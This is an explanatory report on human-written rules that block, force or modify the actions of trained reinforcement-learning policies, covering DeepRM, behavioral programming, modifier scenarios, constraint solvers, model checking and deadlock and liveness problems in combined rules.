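# Human-written rules that block or force the actions of learned policies

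## What it means for a rule to veto a learned policy

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program through trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical score. Training produces a policy: a function, today usually a neural network, that maps the current situation to an action. Engineers who deploy such a network often write rules that replace its chosen action with something else under specified conditions. Job schedulers, video streamers, robots and drones have all run with such rules.

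*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) presented DeepRM, a scheduler for computer clusters that learns its strategy instead of following a hand-written one. Its network takes up to ten waiting jobs as input and either starts one of them or passes, which means that it starts nothing more for now and lets time move on. In simulations with 30% more work arriving than the cluster could handle, jobs took on average 2.81 times their ideal duration under DeepRM, compared with 4.59 times under the best hand-written scheduler in the comparison. But *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) recounts that the trained network sometimes picked an empty queue slot and tried to assign processors and memory to a job that did not exist. Mao and colleagues handled this in their code, outside the network: whenever the network chose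 an empty slot, the program changed the choice to "pass".

### How a policy arrives at an action

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In DeepRM it consists of a chart of the resources already taken over the next twenty timesteps, plus the demands of the waiting jobs. An action is an option available in that state. After each action, the environment, meaning everything outside the policy, moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that rates the step. DeepRM's reward is negative because each unfinished job subtracts one divided by its ideal duration at every timestep. A job that needs two timesteps therefore subtracts half a point for every timestep it spends in the system. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

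The standard formal framework for this is the Markov decision process. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write it as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r is the reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process reached that state.

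Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives an example of an agent that stands either on hard ground (A) or on sand (B), and can move or stay. Moving from A reaches B with probability 0.8. Staying in B earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the best policy moves when in A and stays when in B. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in B forever collects a return of 10. Suppose a rule now forbids staying in B because somebody decides the sand is dangerous. The return falls to 0 under every policy, because staying in B was the only action that earned a reward. Most vetoes reduce the return by much less, depending on how much worse the best remaining action is.

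A network outputs one score per action, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. In a cut-down DeepRM with a job waiting in slot 1, nothing in slot 2, and the option to pass, scores of 1 for slot 1, 2 for slot 2 and 0 for passing give probabilities of about 24%, 67% and 9%. The program can then draw an action at random with these probabilities (sampling) or take the one with the highest score (greedy choice). Learners sample during training because they have to try different actions. In Santana's experiments with a cart that balances a pole, rewards varied widely from run to run when the program sampled, but the same policies reached the maximum of 500 in every run when they chose greedily.

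These terms also apply to language models, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025). Control engineers have older names for the same things. They call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they use costs instead of rewards (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

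### The override rule

Katz defines an override rule as a triple (P, Q, α). P is a condition on the network's inputs, Q is a condition on its outputs, and α is an action. When P and Q both hold, the system executes α, whatever the network chose. The proposed action is the one the policy chooses, and the executed action is the one the system takes after applying the rules.

Katz's running example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two possible actions, y₁ and y₂. The inputs x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 produce a score of 1 for y₁ and 0 for y₂, so the network proposes y₁. Add the rule

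(x₁ > 0 and x₂ < x₁, true, y₂).

The input condition holds, since 1 > 0 and 0 < 1. The output condition is simply "true", which always holds. The executed action is therefore y₂. If the modeler replaces "true" with "the score of y₂ exceeds 10", the rule no longer applies to this input, because that score is 0, and y₁ goes through. DeepRM's repair fits the same mold, with one triple per queue slot: P is "slot i is empty", Q is "slot i has the highest score", and α is "pass". (Under sampling, Q would have to refer to the action actually drawn.)

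A triple of this form forces an action. A blocking rule instead removes one or more actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. Katz rebuilds the DeepRM repair as a blocking rule. It blocks the selection of any empty slot, and if the network's highest-scoring action is blocked, the system takes the allowed action with the next-highest score. The rule never blocks "Pass", so at least one action always remains.

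The forcing rule and the blocking rule can behave differently. In the cut-down example, the network's greedy proposal is slot 2, which is empty. The forcing rule changes this to "pass", so the clock advances and the real job in slot 1 waits. The blocking rule rules out slot 2 and starts the job in slot 1, which had the next-best score. If that job needs two timesteps and the cluster had room for it, the forcing rule lowers the reward by half a point. Both rules keep the nonexistent job from getting resources, but only the blocking rule uses the network's scores for the other actions. Forcing is a special case of blocking, as Katz points out, since a rule that blocks every action but one forces that one.

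When actions are quantities, such as a steering angle or a motor's thrust, the rule layer (all the rules together with the mechanism that combines them) has a third option, which is to modify the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues describe this as projection, executing the safe action closest to the proposed one. If the policy outputs a thrust of 1.0 and only values up to 0.8 are safe, the motor gets 0.8. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and a list like "slot 1, slot 2, pass" may not have a sensible one. The system can then execute a fallback action instead, either a safe action drawn at random or the output of a separate failsafe controller. Krasowski and colleagues note that the failsafe controller is sometimes the only feasible option, because computing the full set of safe actions takes too long while the system is running.

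### Safety and liveness

A veto suits some requirements better than others. A safety requirement demands that something bad never happens, and a liveness requirement demands that something good eventually happens. A finite record can prove that a safety requirement was breached, such as a flight record that shows a drone hitting a building. If the drone must eventually reach its destination, no finite record can prove that it has failed, because it might still get there. The article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example "every request must be answered within five time units", which sounds like a liveness requirement but is a safety requirement, because five units without an answer prove a breach.

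A rule can secure many safety requirements by blocking an unsafe action at the right step. Liveness requirements, under which something good must eventually happen, are harder to enforce because it is unclear when the rule should step in. The policy might have done the good thing by itself a moment later, making the intervention needless.

Katz gives the example of Custard, a learned controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Under steady conditions, the controller could keep the same rate forever, never trying a higher one and so never detecting unused capacity. After ten consecutive rounds with identical inputs and outputs, Katz's rule blocks the repeated output once, and the controller has to pick something else. (A bare triple cannot express this, because it covers a single evaluation of the network and has no memory.) The rule works, but it differs slightly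 from the original requirement that the controller eventually try a higher rate. It replaces "eventually" with a deadline of ten identical rounds, which makes it a safety requirement, and it guarantees only a different rate, which could be lower. Katz also offers a variant without a deadline, which blocks the repeated output with a small probability in each round, so that the interruption eventually comes with probability 1.

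For some liveness goals, a rule only has to keep the policy out of states from which the goal is impossible to reach. For example, a rule can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. The rule's author still depends on the policy to fly the drone there.

### Before or after training

Engineers can add a rule after a policy is trained or keep it active during training. If they add it afterwards, the policy has not learned to account for it, and the rule's interventions may lead to states outside the training distribution, meaning states the policy rarely or never visited in training. If the rule is active during training, the policy learns with it as part of the environment. The rule also protects against harmful actions during training, when the policy must try actions whose consequences it does not yet know. This protection is important on a real robot but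 matters little in a simulator.

DeepRM is a borderline case. The override was code around the network, but Mao and colleagues had already set up the training environment so that an invalid choice advanced the clock, just as passing did. Their example of an invalid choice is a job too large for the free resources. If an empty slot also counted as invalid, which seems likely, the override only repeated what had already happened in training, and it led to no unfamiliar states. This would also explain the fault, since choosing an empty slot would have earned the same reward as passing, so nothing in training favored one over the other.

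### Why keep the rules outside the network

Nobody can fix the network instead by opening it and correcting a faulty line. DeepRM's network has 89,451 adjustable numbers, which is very small by current standards, and no identifiable handful of them is responsible for the mistake with empty slots. Mathematical verification can sometimes establish whether a network makes a given mistake anywhere in a range of inputs, but it works poorly on large networks. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used DeepRM as a test case, along with the video streamer Pensieve and the congestion controller Aurora, partly because their moderate size keeps verification tractable. Katz adds that finding a fault does not settle how to repair it.

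Another alternative is to penalize the bad action during training, which often helps but doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid it. Krasowski and colleagues note that the policy may exploit a detail the reward overlooks, and that even a policy trained on a correct reward can fail in states unlike those it trained on. Softmax also turns every finite score into a probability above zero, so if the policy samples its actions, a penalty can only make the bad action rare, while a veto that works as intended makes it impossible.

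Researchers found further undesirable behavior in DeepRM years after its release, and an engineer can add a rule for a newly discovered fault without changing the network. Katz also expects different modelers to add rules to one system over its lifetime, each with a different concern, such as empty slots or jobs that never run.

Katz thinks that adding more rules won't eventually make the network redundant, because rules mostly forbid actions and the network still has to rank the ones that remain. This is convincing for rules that block actions, but less so for rules that force them, since a rule layer that dictates the action in most states leaves the network few decisions to make.

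### Forerunners

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed the subsumption architecture, which builds a robot's control system from layers that each produce a working behavior. Higher layers can suppress the signals of lower ones. A year later Ramadge and Wonham published their theory of supervisory control, in which a high-level controller may disable certain actions of the process beneath it but leaves the rest alone. The Simplex architecture, developed by control engineers in the 1990s, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system back to safety.

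The equivalent in computer security is runtime enforcement, in which a monitor watches a running program and intervenes before the program breaks a rule. Security researchers call that rule a "policy", a word this report uses for what the rule constrains. Shields are rule layers that software computes from a formal safety specification. They began as runtime enforcement for conventional systems, and the first work on shields for reinforcement learning appeared in 2018.

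DeepRM's overrides were free-form Python inside the module that runs the network, and used none of this machinery. Katz criticizes such code because it doesn't make clear which rule prevails when two apply at once.

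## How independently written rules are combined into one decision

Suppose two engineers each add a rule to DeepRM's code. The empty-slot rule changes any choice of an empty slot to "pass". The waiting rule starts the job in slot 1 whenever the choice is "pass" and that job has waited more than fifty timesteps. Suppose the network then chooses an empty slot while slot 1 holds such a job. If the empty-slot rule runs first, it changes the choice to "pass", and the waiting rule then starts the job. If the waiting rule runs first, it does nothing because the choice is not yet "pass". The empty-slot rule then changes the choice to "pass", and the job keeps waiting. Neither engineer decided the outcome, which depends on whose rule comes earlier in the file.

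Katz avoids the problem by writing the rules in behavioral programming, a style of programming that David Harel, Assaf Marron and Gera Weiss introduced in 2010. A behavioral program consists of scenarios, short pieces of code that each deal with one requirement. (Papers on the subject also use the names scenario-based programming and scenario-based modeling, and many call a scenario a b-thread.)

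### One step of a behavioral program

The scenarios run side by side and never call one another. Each runs until a synchronization point, where it pauses and submits three sets of events to a central mechanism, which *BPjs* (2018) calls the event arbiter. An event is a named occurrence, such as "add hot water" or "start the job in slot 3". Requested events are those the scenario proposes, waited-for events are those it doesn't propose but reacts to if they occur, and blocked events are those that must not occur for now.

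Once every scenario has paused, the arbiter picks one event that at least one scenario requests and no scenario blocks. The scenarios that requested or waited for that event resume and run to their next synchronization point. The rest stay paused, and their requests, waits and blocks still apply when the arbiter picks the next event.

*BPjs* gives the example of a rule against switching an air conditioner back on within a minute of switching it off. The scenario for this rule waits for the "off" event, blocks the "on" event for sixty clock ticks, then waits for "off" again. Its position in its code serves as memory, which the bare triple (P, Q, α) lacks.

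A scenario object over a set of events E is a tuple ⟨Q, δ, q₀, R, B⟩. Q is the set of the scenario's states, one for each synchronization point, and q₀ is the initial state. R(q) and B(q) are the sets of events that the scenario requests and blocks in state q. The transition function δ(q, e) gives the state, or the possible states, that the scenario moves to when event e occurs. Waited-for events are those that move the scenario to a new state although it doesn't request them. They need no separate set because δ already covers them.

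With n scenarios in states q₁ to qₙ, the enabled events are

(R₁(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(qₙ)) − (B₁(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Bₙ(qₙ)),

that is, the union of all requests minus the union of all blocks. The arbiter has to pick from this set, and if the set is empty, the program is in deadlock. A union comes out the same in whatever order one takes it, so it no longer matters which rule comes first in the file. One block also outweighs any number of requests.

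### Adding a requirement without editing old code

The standard teaching example controls two water taps. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which one scenario requests the event HOT three times and another requests COLD three times. Each event pours a small amount of water. If the program contains nothing else, the six events can occur in any of 20 orders.

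Later, somebody decides that two HOT events in a row are unsafe. The programmer could rewrite the hot-water scenario, but behavioral programming encourages adding a third scenario instead. This one has two states and requests nothing in either. In the state "free" it blocks nothing, and a HOT event moves it to the state "just poured". There it blocks HOT until another event occurs, which moves it back to "free". One possible run looks like this:

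| Step | Requested | Blocked | Enabled | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HOT, COLD | none | HOT, COLD | HOT |
| 2 | HOT, COLD | HOT | COLD | COLD |
| 3 | HOT, COLD | none | HOT, COLD | COLD |
| 4 | HOT, COLD | none | HOT, COLD | HOT |
| 5 | HOT, COLD | HOT | COLD | COLD |
| 6 | HOT | none | HOT | HOT |

Only 4 of the 20 orders satisfy the new requirement. *From Stories to Bugs* (2026) has a larger example, in which one scenario requests three presses of a green button and another requests ten presses of a red one. The presses can interleave in 286 ways. Adding one scenario that forbids two green presses in a row cuts this to 165, without changing the two original scenarios.

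These counts include only runs that finish. An arbiter that picks at random can also pour all three cold portions and then one hot portion. The new scenario then blocks HOT and no scenario requests anything else, so the program deadlocks even though each scenario does what its author intended.

### The network as one more scenario

Katz fits a neural network into this scheme by wrapping it in its own scenario. Each decision then takes two events, an input event that carries the current state and an output event. The network's scenario waits for the input event, runs the network, and requests all the possible output events at once. Rule scenarios can also wait for the input event and inspect it. They can wait for output events or block them, but not request them, so an output event occurs only in response to an input event.

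The scenario requests every output, not just the one the network scores highest, so that blocking one action leaves the others enabled. If it requested only the highest-scoring output, blocking that output would leave nothing enabled. Basic behavioral programming does not specify how to choose among the enabled actions. In Katz's scheme, the system takes the enabled output with the highest score.

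The DeepRM repair becomes a scenario of a few lines. In the notation of BPpy, a Python library for behavioral programming, it would look roughly like this, with `y[0]` as the event for "pass" and `y[1]` to `y[5]` as the events for starting a job from one of five slots:

```python
@thread
def no_empty_slots():
    while True:
        state = yield sync(waitFor=any_input)
        empty = [y[i] for i in range(1, 6) if is_empty(state, i)]
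        yield sync(waitFor=any_output, block=empty)
```

Each `yield` is a synchronization point. As before, the rule never blocks "pass".

A scenario can also force an action by blocking all the others. Rewritten this way, the waiting rule for DeepRM blocks everything except slot 1 once the job there has waited more than fifty timesteps. Combined with the empty-slot rule, this starts the old job, whichever rule the engineers wrote first. (This version steps in whatever the network proposes, while the original acted only on a "pass".)

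### Choosing again after a block

In this example, DeepRM has five queue slots and therefore six actions. Two engineers have independently written rules for it. The empty-slot rule blocks slots 3 and 5, which hold no jobs. A reserve rule keeps two processors free for urgent work and blocks slot 2, because the job there would take the last free processors. The scores in the table are invented, and the third column shows the probabilities that softmax produces from them.

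| Action | Score | Probability | Blocked by | Probability among allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 0.5 | 4.4% | none | 18.6% |
| slot 1 | 1.0 | 7.3% | none | 30.7% |
| slot 2 | 2.0 | 19.8% | reserve rule | 0 |
| slot 3 | 3.0 | 53.8% | empty-slot rule | 0 |
| slot 4 | 1.5 | 12.0% | none | 50.6% |
| slot 5 | 0.0 | 2.7% | empty-slot rule | 0 |

The network scores slot 3 highest and slot 2 next, but the rules block both. The enabled set is pass, slot 1 and slot 4, so under Katz's method the system starts the job in slot 4. With only the empty-slot rule, the system would have started the job in slot 2, and with only the reserve rule, it would have tried to start a nonexistent job in slot 3.

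*Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* (Ashrov and Katz, 2023) uses a different method for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. The program draws an action at random according to the policy's probabilities and repeats until it gets one that no rule blocks. In the table, the allowed actions have a combined probability of 23.7%, so the program needs 4.2 draws on average, and about one decision in fifteen takes more than ten. The three allowed actions keep their relative probabilities, and the job in slot 4 starts about half the time.

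Taking the action with the next-highest score is faster and more predictable than resampling, but it always gives the same substitute in the same state. A robot in a corner could replace a blocked left turn with a right turn, then a blocked right turn with a left turn, and alternate between the two forever. Random draws would eventually break the pattern. If the policy sampled its actions in training, resampling also keeps some of that randomness.

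Resampling gets slow when the network puts nearly all its probability on blocked actions. If the allowed actions have only 0.1% of the probability, the program needs a thousand draws on average, which may be too many for a moving robot. The program can sample from the same distribution in one draw by setting the blocked probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest to sum to one.

### Rules that depend on the network's choice

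Some rules must depend on which action the network chose in the current step. For example, if a robot should never turn fast and the network picks a fast left turn, the robot should turn left slowly, and likewise for the right. Suppose the network gives a fast left turn a score of 3, going forward 2.5, and a slow left turn 1. A rule that only blocks fast turns leaves going forward with the highest score, so the robot drives straight ahead, perhaps into the obstacle that the turn would have avoided.

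An ordinary scenario can't express the rule as intended, because all scenarios submit their sets before the arbiter picks an action. By the time a scenario can react to the pick, the robot is already turning. This is a problem when the replacement action depends on the action it replaces. It didn't matter for DeepRM, whose override rule has the output condition "slot i has the highest score". The blocking version can drop that condition, since blocking an empty slot does no harm when the network prefers another action.

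Ashrov and Katz discuss a workaround that uses proxy events. The network's scenario requests stand-ins for the real actions, such as "proposes fast left". Another scenario waits for the stand-in and then requests the real action, in this case a slow left turn. This works within the ordinary rules, but it adds an event for every output and another synchronization point to every decision. Programmers also have to edit the network's scenario and make each existing rule that blocks or waits for an output refer to the right one of the two events. A block on the real action can also come too late. If another rule blocks the slow left turn, it does so after the program has chosen "proposes fast left", when the network's other options are no longer being requested.

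Ashrov and Katz therefore extend behavioral programming with modifier scenarios. A modifier scenario has states, a start state and transitions like any other scenario, but it has a function f in place of R and B. After the other scenarios submit their sets, f takes the modifier's current state, the set of requested events and the set of blocked events, and returns the event to trigger. It receives the blocked set so that it can choose a replacement that no other scenario blocks.

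This suits networks such as the congestion controller Aurora, which outputs a single number, the change in the sending rate. The network's scenario requests one event with that number attached, so the requested set shows what the network chose, and f can return a smaller change. If the scenario instead requests all the network's outputs, as in DeepRM, the events would have to include their scores for f to identify the one the network ranked highest.

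With modifiers, the order in which rules are applied can matter again. Suppose one rule halves every increase in the sending rate and another caps increases at 10%. If the network proposes a 30% increase, halving first gives 15%, which the cap reduces to 10%. Capping first gives 10%, which the other rule halves to 5%. Blocks don't have this problem, because two blocks forbid the same actions in either order. It therefore makes sense to write rules as blocks where possible and use modifiers only when the replacement action depends on the proposed one.

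### Actions that are numbers

A drone can climb and turn in the same step, each at any rate within a range, so an arbiter that picks one event from a finite list doesn't suit it. *On-the-Fly Construction of Composite Events in Scenario-Based Modeling Using Constraint Solvers* (Katz, Marron and colleagues, 2019) replaces the lists with formulas. At each synchronization point, every scenario submits constraints on a set of shared variables. A constraint solver then searches for values that satisfy the combined formula, and the program uses those values for that step. If there are none, the program is in deadlock.

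In their drone example, v is the vertical angular velocity and h the horizontal one, with positive h for a right turn. Four scenarios contribute:

- The drone's mechanical limits require −5 ≤ v ≤ 5.
- They also require −10 ≤ h ≤ 10.
- The navigation scenario needs a right turn of at least 6 degrees per second, so h ≥ 6.
- A sensor has detected a wire ahead, and its scenario demands a left turn or a climb, so h ≤ −3 or v ≥ 2.

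The navigation constraint excludes a left turn, so the drone has to climb, and nobody had to write a rule for the combination of a right turn and a wire. Any h from 6 to 10 works with any v from 2 to 5, and Katz, Marron and colleagues give h = 8, v = 3 as a possible solution.

Ordinary behavioral programming is a special case of this, with a single variable that stands for the event. The combined formula then requires the event to equal one of the requested events and none of the blocked ones.

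When a neural network proposes the values, the solver should return the allowed values closest to the proposal. Suppose the network proposes h = 4 and v = 0. The nearest allowed values are h = 6 and v = 2, but a plain solver may return h = 10 and v = 5. In the framework, the modeler supplies a composition rule, which determines how the constraints combine and can include a quantity to optimize. If that quantity is the distance from the network's proposal, minimizing it gives the projection that Krasowski and colleagues describe.

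The rule for combining constraints can also cause mistakes. In their Python implementation, Katz and colleagues let scenarios label a constraint "must" or "may". Every "must" constraint has to hold, but the solver needs to satisfy only one "may" constraint, just as an event needs only one request. Suppose one scenario submits x₁ > 50 and another submits x₂ > 50, both as "may". The solver can return x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 51, which satisfies the combined formula, although whoever wrote the x₁ scenario never intended to allow such a low value. Katz and colleagues suggest solving separately for each group of variables, or looking for the solution that satisfies the most "may" constraints.

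The solver has to run at every step, and its speed depends on the problem. Yaacov and colleagues compared BPpy programs that use the solver Z3 with programs that list every event separately. One test was a game in which a stepmother pours water into a ring of buckets and Cinderella empties neighboring ones. The program that lists events needs one for every combination of water levels, and its running time grew exponentially with bucket capacity, while the solver program's stayed constant. In another test, the programs had to find a point outside a regular polygon but inside the circle around it. Listing events was about as fast as using the solver or faster until the polygon had 164 edges, after which the running time with listed events rose sharply.

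### What stays shared

In ordinary behavioral programming, a new scenario can block more actions, but it can't unblock one that an existing scenario blocks. This is the main benefit for safety, because a requirement that relies on blocks still holds however many scenarios are added. The additions may still make the system worse at its task or stop it altogether.

The rules can also be checked automatically without analyzing the network. A model checker, a program that explores all possible runs of a system, can treat the network as a scenario that may select any enabled output. If a safety requirement holds for every selection, it holds whatever scores the network gives. The checker still needs a model of the inputs that can occur. BPpy includes a checker that examines each scenario separately and then combines the results in symbolic form. In tests by Yaacov and colleagues, it checked a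 water-tap program with 158,901 states in 5.1 seconds, while the older BPjs checker, which goes through the states one by one, hadn't finished after an hour. But on a six-person version of the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about shared resources, the symbolic checker ran out of time, while BPjs needed 57 seconds.

*From Domain Knowledge to Composable Reactive Code* (Ashrov, Yaacov and Katz, 2026) tested modularity on Taki, a card game in which players try to get rid of their cards. Its program divides the work much as Katz does between a network and its rules. One scenario per player requests every card in that player's hand, legal or not, and separate rule scenarios block the illegal ones. Strategy scenarios request the preferred cards again at a higher priority, and the arbiter picks at random among the enabled events with the highest priority. The language model GPT-5.4 wrote one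 such strategy, which was added to the existing program and won 64.9% of its games against a player that chose legal cards at random.

The researchers then combined this strategy with a handwritten scenario that holds back one type of card in certain situations. They ran 40,000 games without a runtime error, a deadlock or a draw. This is good evidence that this combination works, but Ashrov and colleagues caution that it doesn't guarantee other scenarios will combine without conflict. In Taki, a player who has no legal card to play can usually take one from the deck, which probably makes deadlock less likely than in a system without such a default.

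Rules written independently can fail when one should make an exception for another. *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (Berzack and Katz, 2025) describes a program that plays Connect4, in which a player wins by lining up four discs. One of its scenarios blocked moves that would let the opponent set up a double threat later. Sometimes a blocked move would have won the game immediately. The scenario that requested the winning move couldn't lift the block, and the blocking scenario had no information about the win.

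Berzack and Katz's solution gives each request and each block its own priority. A request overrides a block if its priority is higher, and the arbiter picks the remaining event with the highest priority. A block with infinite priority, which they call a hard block, still can't be overridden. All other blocks are soft, so a request added later can override them even if they enforce a safety requirement. A system with both kinds should therefore use hard blocks for safety rules and soft blocks only for preferences.

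The priorities also make otherwise unrelated scenarios depend on each other. The Connect4 program defines them in one central class, where a winning move has priority 20,000 and stopping an opponent's threat has 19,900. A programmer who adds a strategy has to choose a number that fits among the existing ones. The convention also differs between programs that use BPpy. Higher numbers are stronger in the Connect4 program but weaker in Taki, so copying a scenario from one to the other would reverse its priorities.

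The scenarios also depend on using the same event names. If one engineer's rule blocks "start slot 2" but the network's scenario requests "run slot 2", the block has no effect, and the arbiter cannot detect the mismatch. The arbiter also waits until every scenario has reached its synchronization point, so one rule stuck in an endless calculation stops the whole program, including the rules that were keeping it safe.

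## When rules conflict or stall the task

Two rules that are harmless on their own can together leave a system with no allowed action. Katz shows this on the small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs y₁ and y₂. One rule forces the system to choose y₂, by blocking y₁, whenever x₁ > 0 and x₂ < x₁. Another rule blocks y₂ after the system has chosen it three times in a row. If the input (2, 1) arrives four times in a row, the system chooses y₂ the first three times, and on the fourth the two rules block both outputs.

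Neither engineer could find this fault by reading only their own rule, and testing one input at a time would miss it too. Ashrov and Katz's *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* describes a scheme in which the program terminates when it reaches a deadlock. A robot's wheels may keep turning after that, because its motor software may hold the last speed it received.

### An action that no rule may block

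The simplest way to keep at least one action enabled, however many rules engineers add, is to reserve an action that the network's scenario always requests and no rule may block. Katz's repair of DeepRM reserves "pass" for this purpose.

The reserved action has to be acceptable in every state, and many systems have no such action. A drone with rotors can usually hover, but an airplane can't stop in midair, and a car on a highway can't always stop safely. The network with outputs y₁ and y₂ has no neutral option either.

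DeepRM can also lose its safe default, "pass". Once the job in slot 1 has waited more than fifty timesteps, the waiting rule from the previous section blocks every action except scheduling that job. The reserve rule blocks any job that would take the last free processors. If the job in slot 1 would take them, the two rules block all six actions. The deadlock is permanent because time in DeepRM advances only when the scheduler passes, so no running job can finish and free its processors.

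The waiting rule could allow "pass", but then the network could pass forever and never start the job. Rules that require progress often have to block the idle action, which protects against deadlock. A better fix is to apply the waiting rule only when the job fits without using the reserve. But then whoever writes the waiting rule has to know about the reserve rule, and behavioral programming was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

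### Checking the rules against every possible network

Katz recommends using a model checker to look for deadlocks after adding each rule. As with safety requirements, the check covers every output the network could produce under the rules. If it finds no deadlock and its model of the inputs is complete, no deadlock can occur with the current network or a retrained one.

The disadvantage is false alarms. In the DeepRM example, the checker would report a run in which the scheduler ignores the job in slot 1 for more than fifty timesteps, though the trained network may never do this. The checker may also try input sequences that never occur, such as (2, 1) repeated forever. An engineer can dismiss such a report only with evidence about the network or its surroundings, and evidence about the network no longer holds once somebody retrains it, so changing the rules is often easier.

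Checking can also take too long. Yaacov and colleagues compared BPpy's symbolic checker with the BPjs checker on several programs. They also ran both in a bounded mode, which examines runs only up to a fixed number of steps. The table gives average times in seconds, with a limit of one hour and 16 GB of memory.

| Program | States | BPpy, all runs | BPjs, all runs | BPpy, bounded | BPjs, bounded |
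|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water taps, 90 portions, 2 cold scenarios | 8,462 | 5.3 | 215.6 | 99.1 | 102.0 |
| Water taps, 90 portions, 3 cold scenarios | 519,151 | 7.4 | timeout | 121.5 | timeout |
| Dining philosophers, 3 people | 106 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Dining philosophers, 6 people | 30,862 | timeout | 56.8 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Dining philosophers, 9 people | 3,299,501 | timeout | out of memory | 11.2 | 5.8 |
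| Tic-tac-toe | 69,502 | timeout | 1,852.1 | 26.1 | 750.6 |

The symbolic checker's running time depends more on the number of different events than on the number of states. It handled half a million states of the tap program in seconds but timed out on tic-tac-toe, which has far fewer. The tap programs in the table have three or four events, tic-tac-toe has 21, and the six-person version of the philosophers has 36. A rule layer with few actions but thousands of possible input events could therefore be difficult for this method.

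Bounded checking was often much faster, but it misses any deadlock that takes longer to develop than the bound allows. It suits games such as tic-tac-toe, where a long enough bound covers every possible run, but for a controller that runs for months it covers only the beginning of the run.

Berzack and Katz found that the checker couldn't cover all of Connect4, so they fixed the opening moves. The checker proved that their program wins from each of six openings, whatever the opponent does. They also used the checker to find games the program lost, then added scenarios to prevent those losses. To confirm a repair, they could add a test scenario that blocks every move except those of the lost game and see whether that game was still possible.

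When checking is infeasible, engineers can monitor test runs. Ashrov and colleagues added one scenario to their Taki program that detects deadlock and another that stops any game after 1,000 player events. The cap catches games that continue without progress, which a deadlock monitor can't detect. None of their 40,000 games deadlocked. Assuming the games are independent, this gives 95% confidence that deadlocks occur in fewer than about one game in 13,000 with the same players and rules.

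### Rules that demand progress

A checker that lets the network choose anything is much less useful for liveness requirements. If DeepRM must eventually start every job, the checker immediately finds a run in which the network passes forever. This result is correct for an arbitrary network, but the engineer learns little from it about the trained one. To get a guarantee that holds for any network, the engineer has to add rules that force progress.

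Katz's rule for the congestion controller Custard does this by blocking the last output after ten identical rounds. Like the repetition rule in the two-output example, it can cause a conflict. For example, a simplified controller can raise, keep or lower its sending rate. After ten rounds of "keep", the progress rule blocks "keep". If another rule blocks "raise" because the network is congested, the controller has to lower its rate. If a third rule blocks "lower" to guarantee a minimum rate, the system deadlocks.

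In Katz's variant, blocks are random, so such a conflict is temporary. If "keep" is the only option left, the system can draw again and soon allow it. With a 10% chance of a block per round, the first block comes after ten rounds on average, but the controller goes ten rounds without one 35% of the time and 44 rounds about 1% of the time.

### How reasonable blocks can prevent a required event

A set of rules can also make a required event impossible long before the program stops. Yaacov and colleagues show this with a program that makes pancake batter. One scenario adds n portions of dry mixture, each of which raises the thickness by one, and another adds n portions of wet mixture, each of which lowers it by one. A range rule keeps the thickness between −b and b to protect the mixer.

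Another scenario includes a request for blueberries, which burst if they go in too early or if the batter is too thick. One rule blocks them until 75% of the mixture is in the bowl. A second blocks them unless the thickness is below zero, which means the bowl holds more wet portions than dry ones.

With n = 4, the blueberries can't be added until six of the eight portions are in the bowl. If the arbiter alternates and starts with a dry portion, the thickness goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. It never drops below zero, so the rule never allows the blueberries. If the arbiter starts with a wet portion, the thickness is −1 after the seventh portion, and the blueberries can go in. The arbiter still has to choose them before the last dry portion, because once all eight portions are in the bowl, the thickness is zero and nothing can lower it.

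The program then deadlocks with the blueberries still requested, because it added the earlier portions in the wrong order. Relaxing the thickness rule at the end would only burst the blueberries. The programmer could prescribe a safe order instead, but Yaacov and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult in larger systems, for example when the ingredients aren't always ready.

Some systems fail in this way without reaching a deadlock. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2024) describes a railway crossing where passenger trains may arrive at any time, while freight and maintenance trains must each arrive at least three times. The program requests exactly three of each. A later rule requires a maintenance train between any two freight trains. If all three maintenance trains come first, only one freight train gets through, because the rule then blocks freight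 trains until another maintenance train arrives, and no scenario requests one. Passenger trains keep running, so an event is always enabled and a search for deadlocks finds nothing.

Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss first tried to repair the program by hand, using the failures a model checker found. They added a rule against consecutive passenger trains early in the run. The rule caused a deadlock once the freight and maintenance trains had finished. Another version sent one train of each type in each of three rounds. It met every requirement but excluded acceptable schedules, such as one that alternated three freight and three maintenance trains before the first passenger train.

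### Marking tasks that must finish

Their proposal lets a scenario mark a synchronization point as "must-finish", which means the scenario may not stay in such states forever. The freight scenario marks each of its three requests this way. Formally, the function Lᵢ is 1 for the marked states of scenario i and 0 for the others. A run is live if, for every scenario i and every time t, Lᵢ is 0 at some later time.

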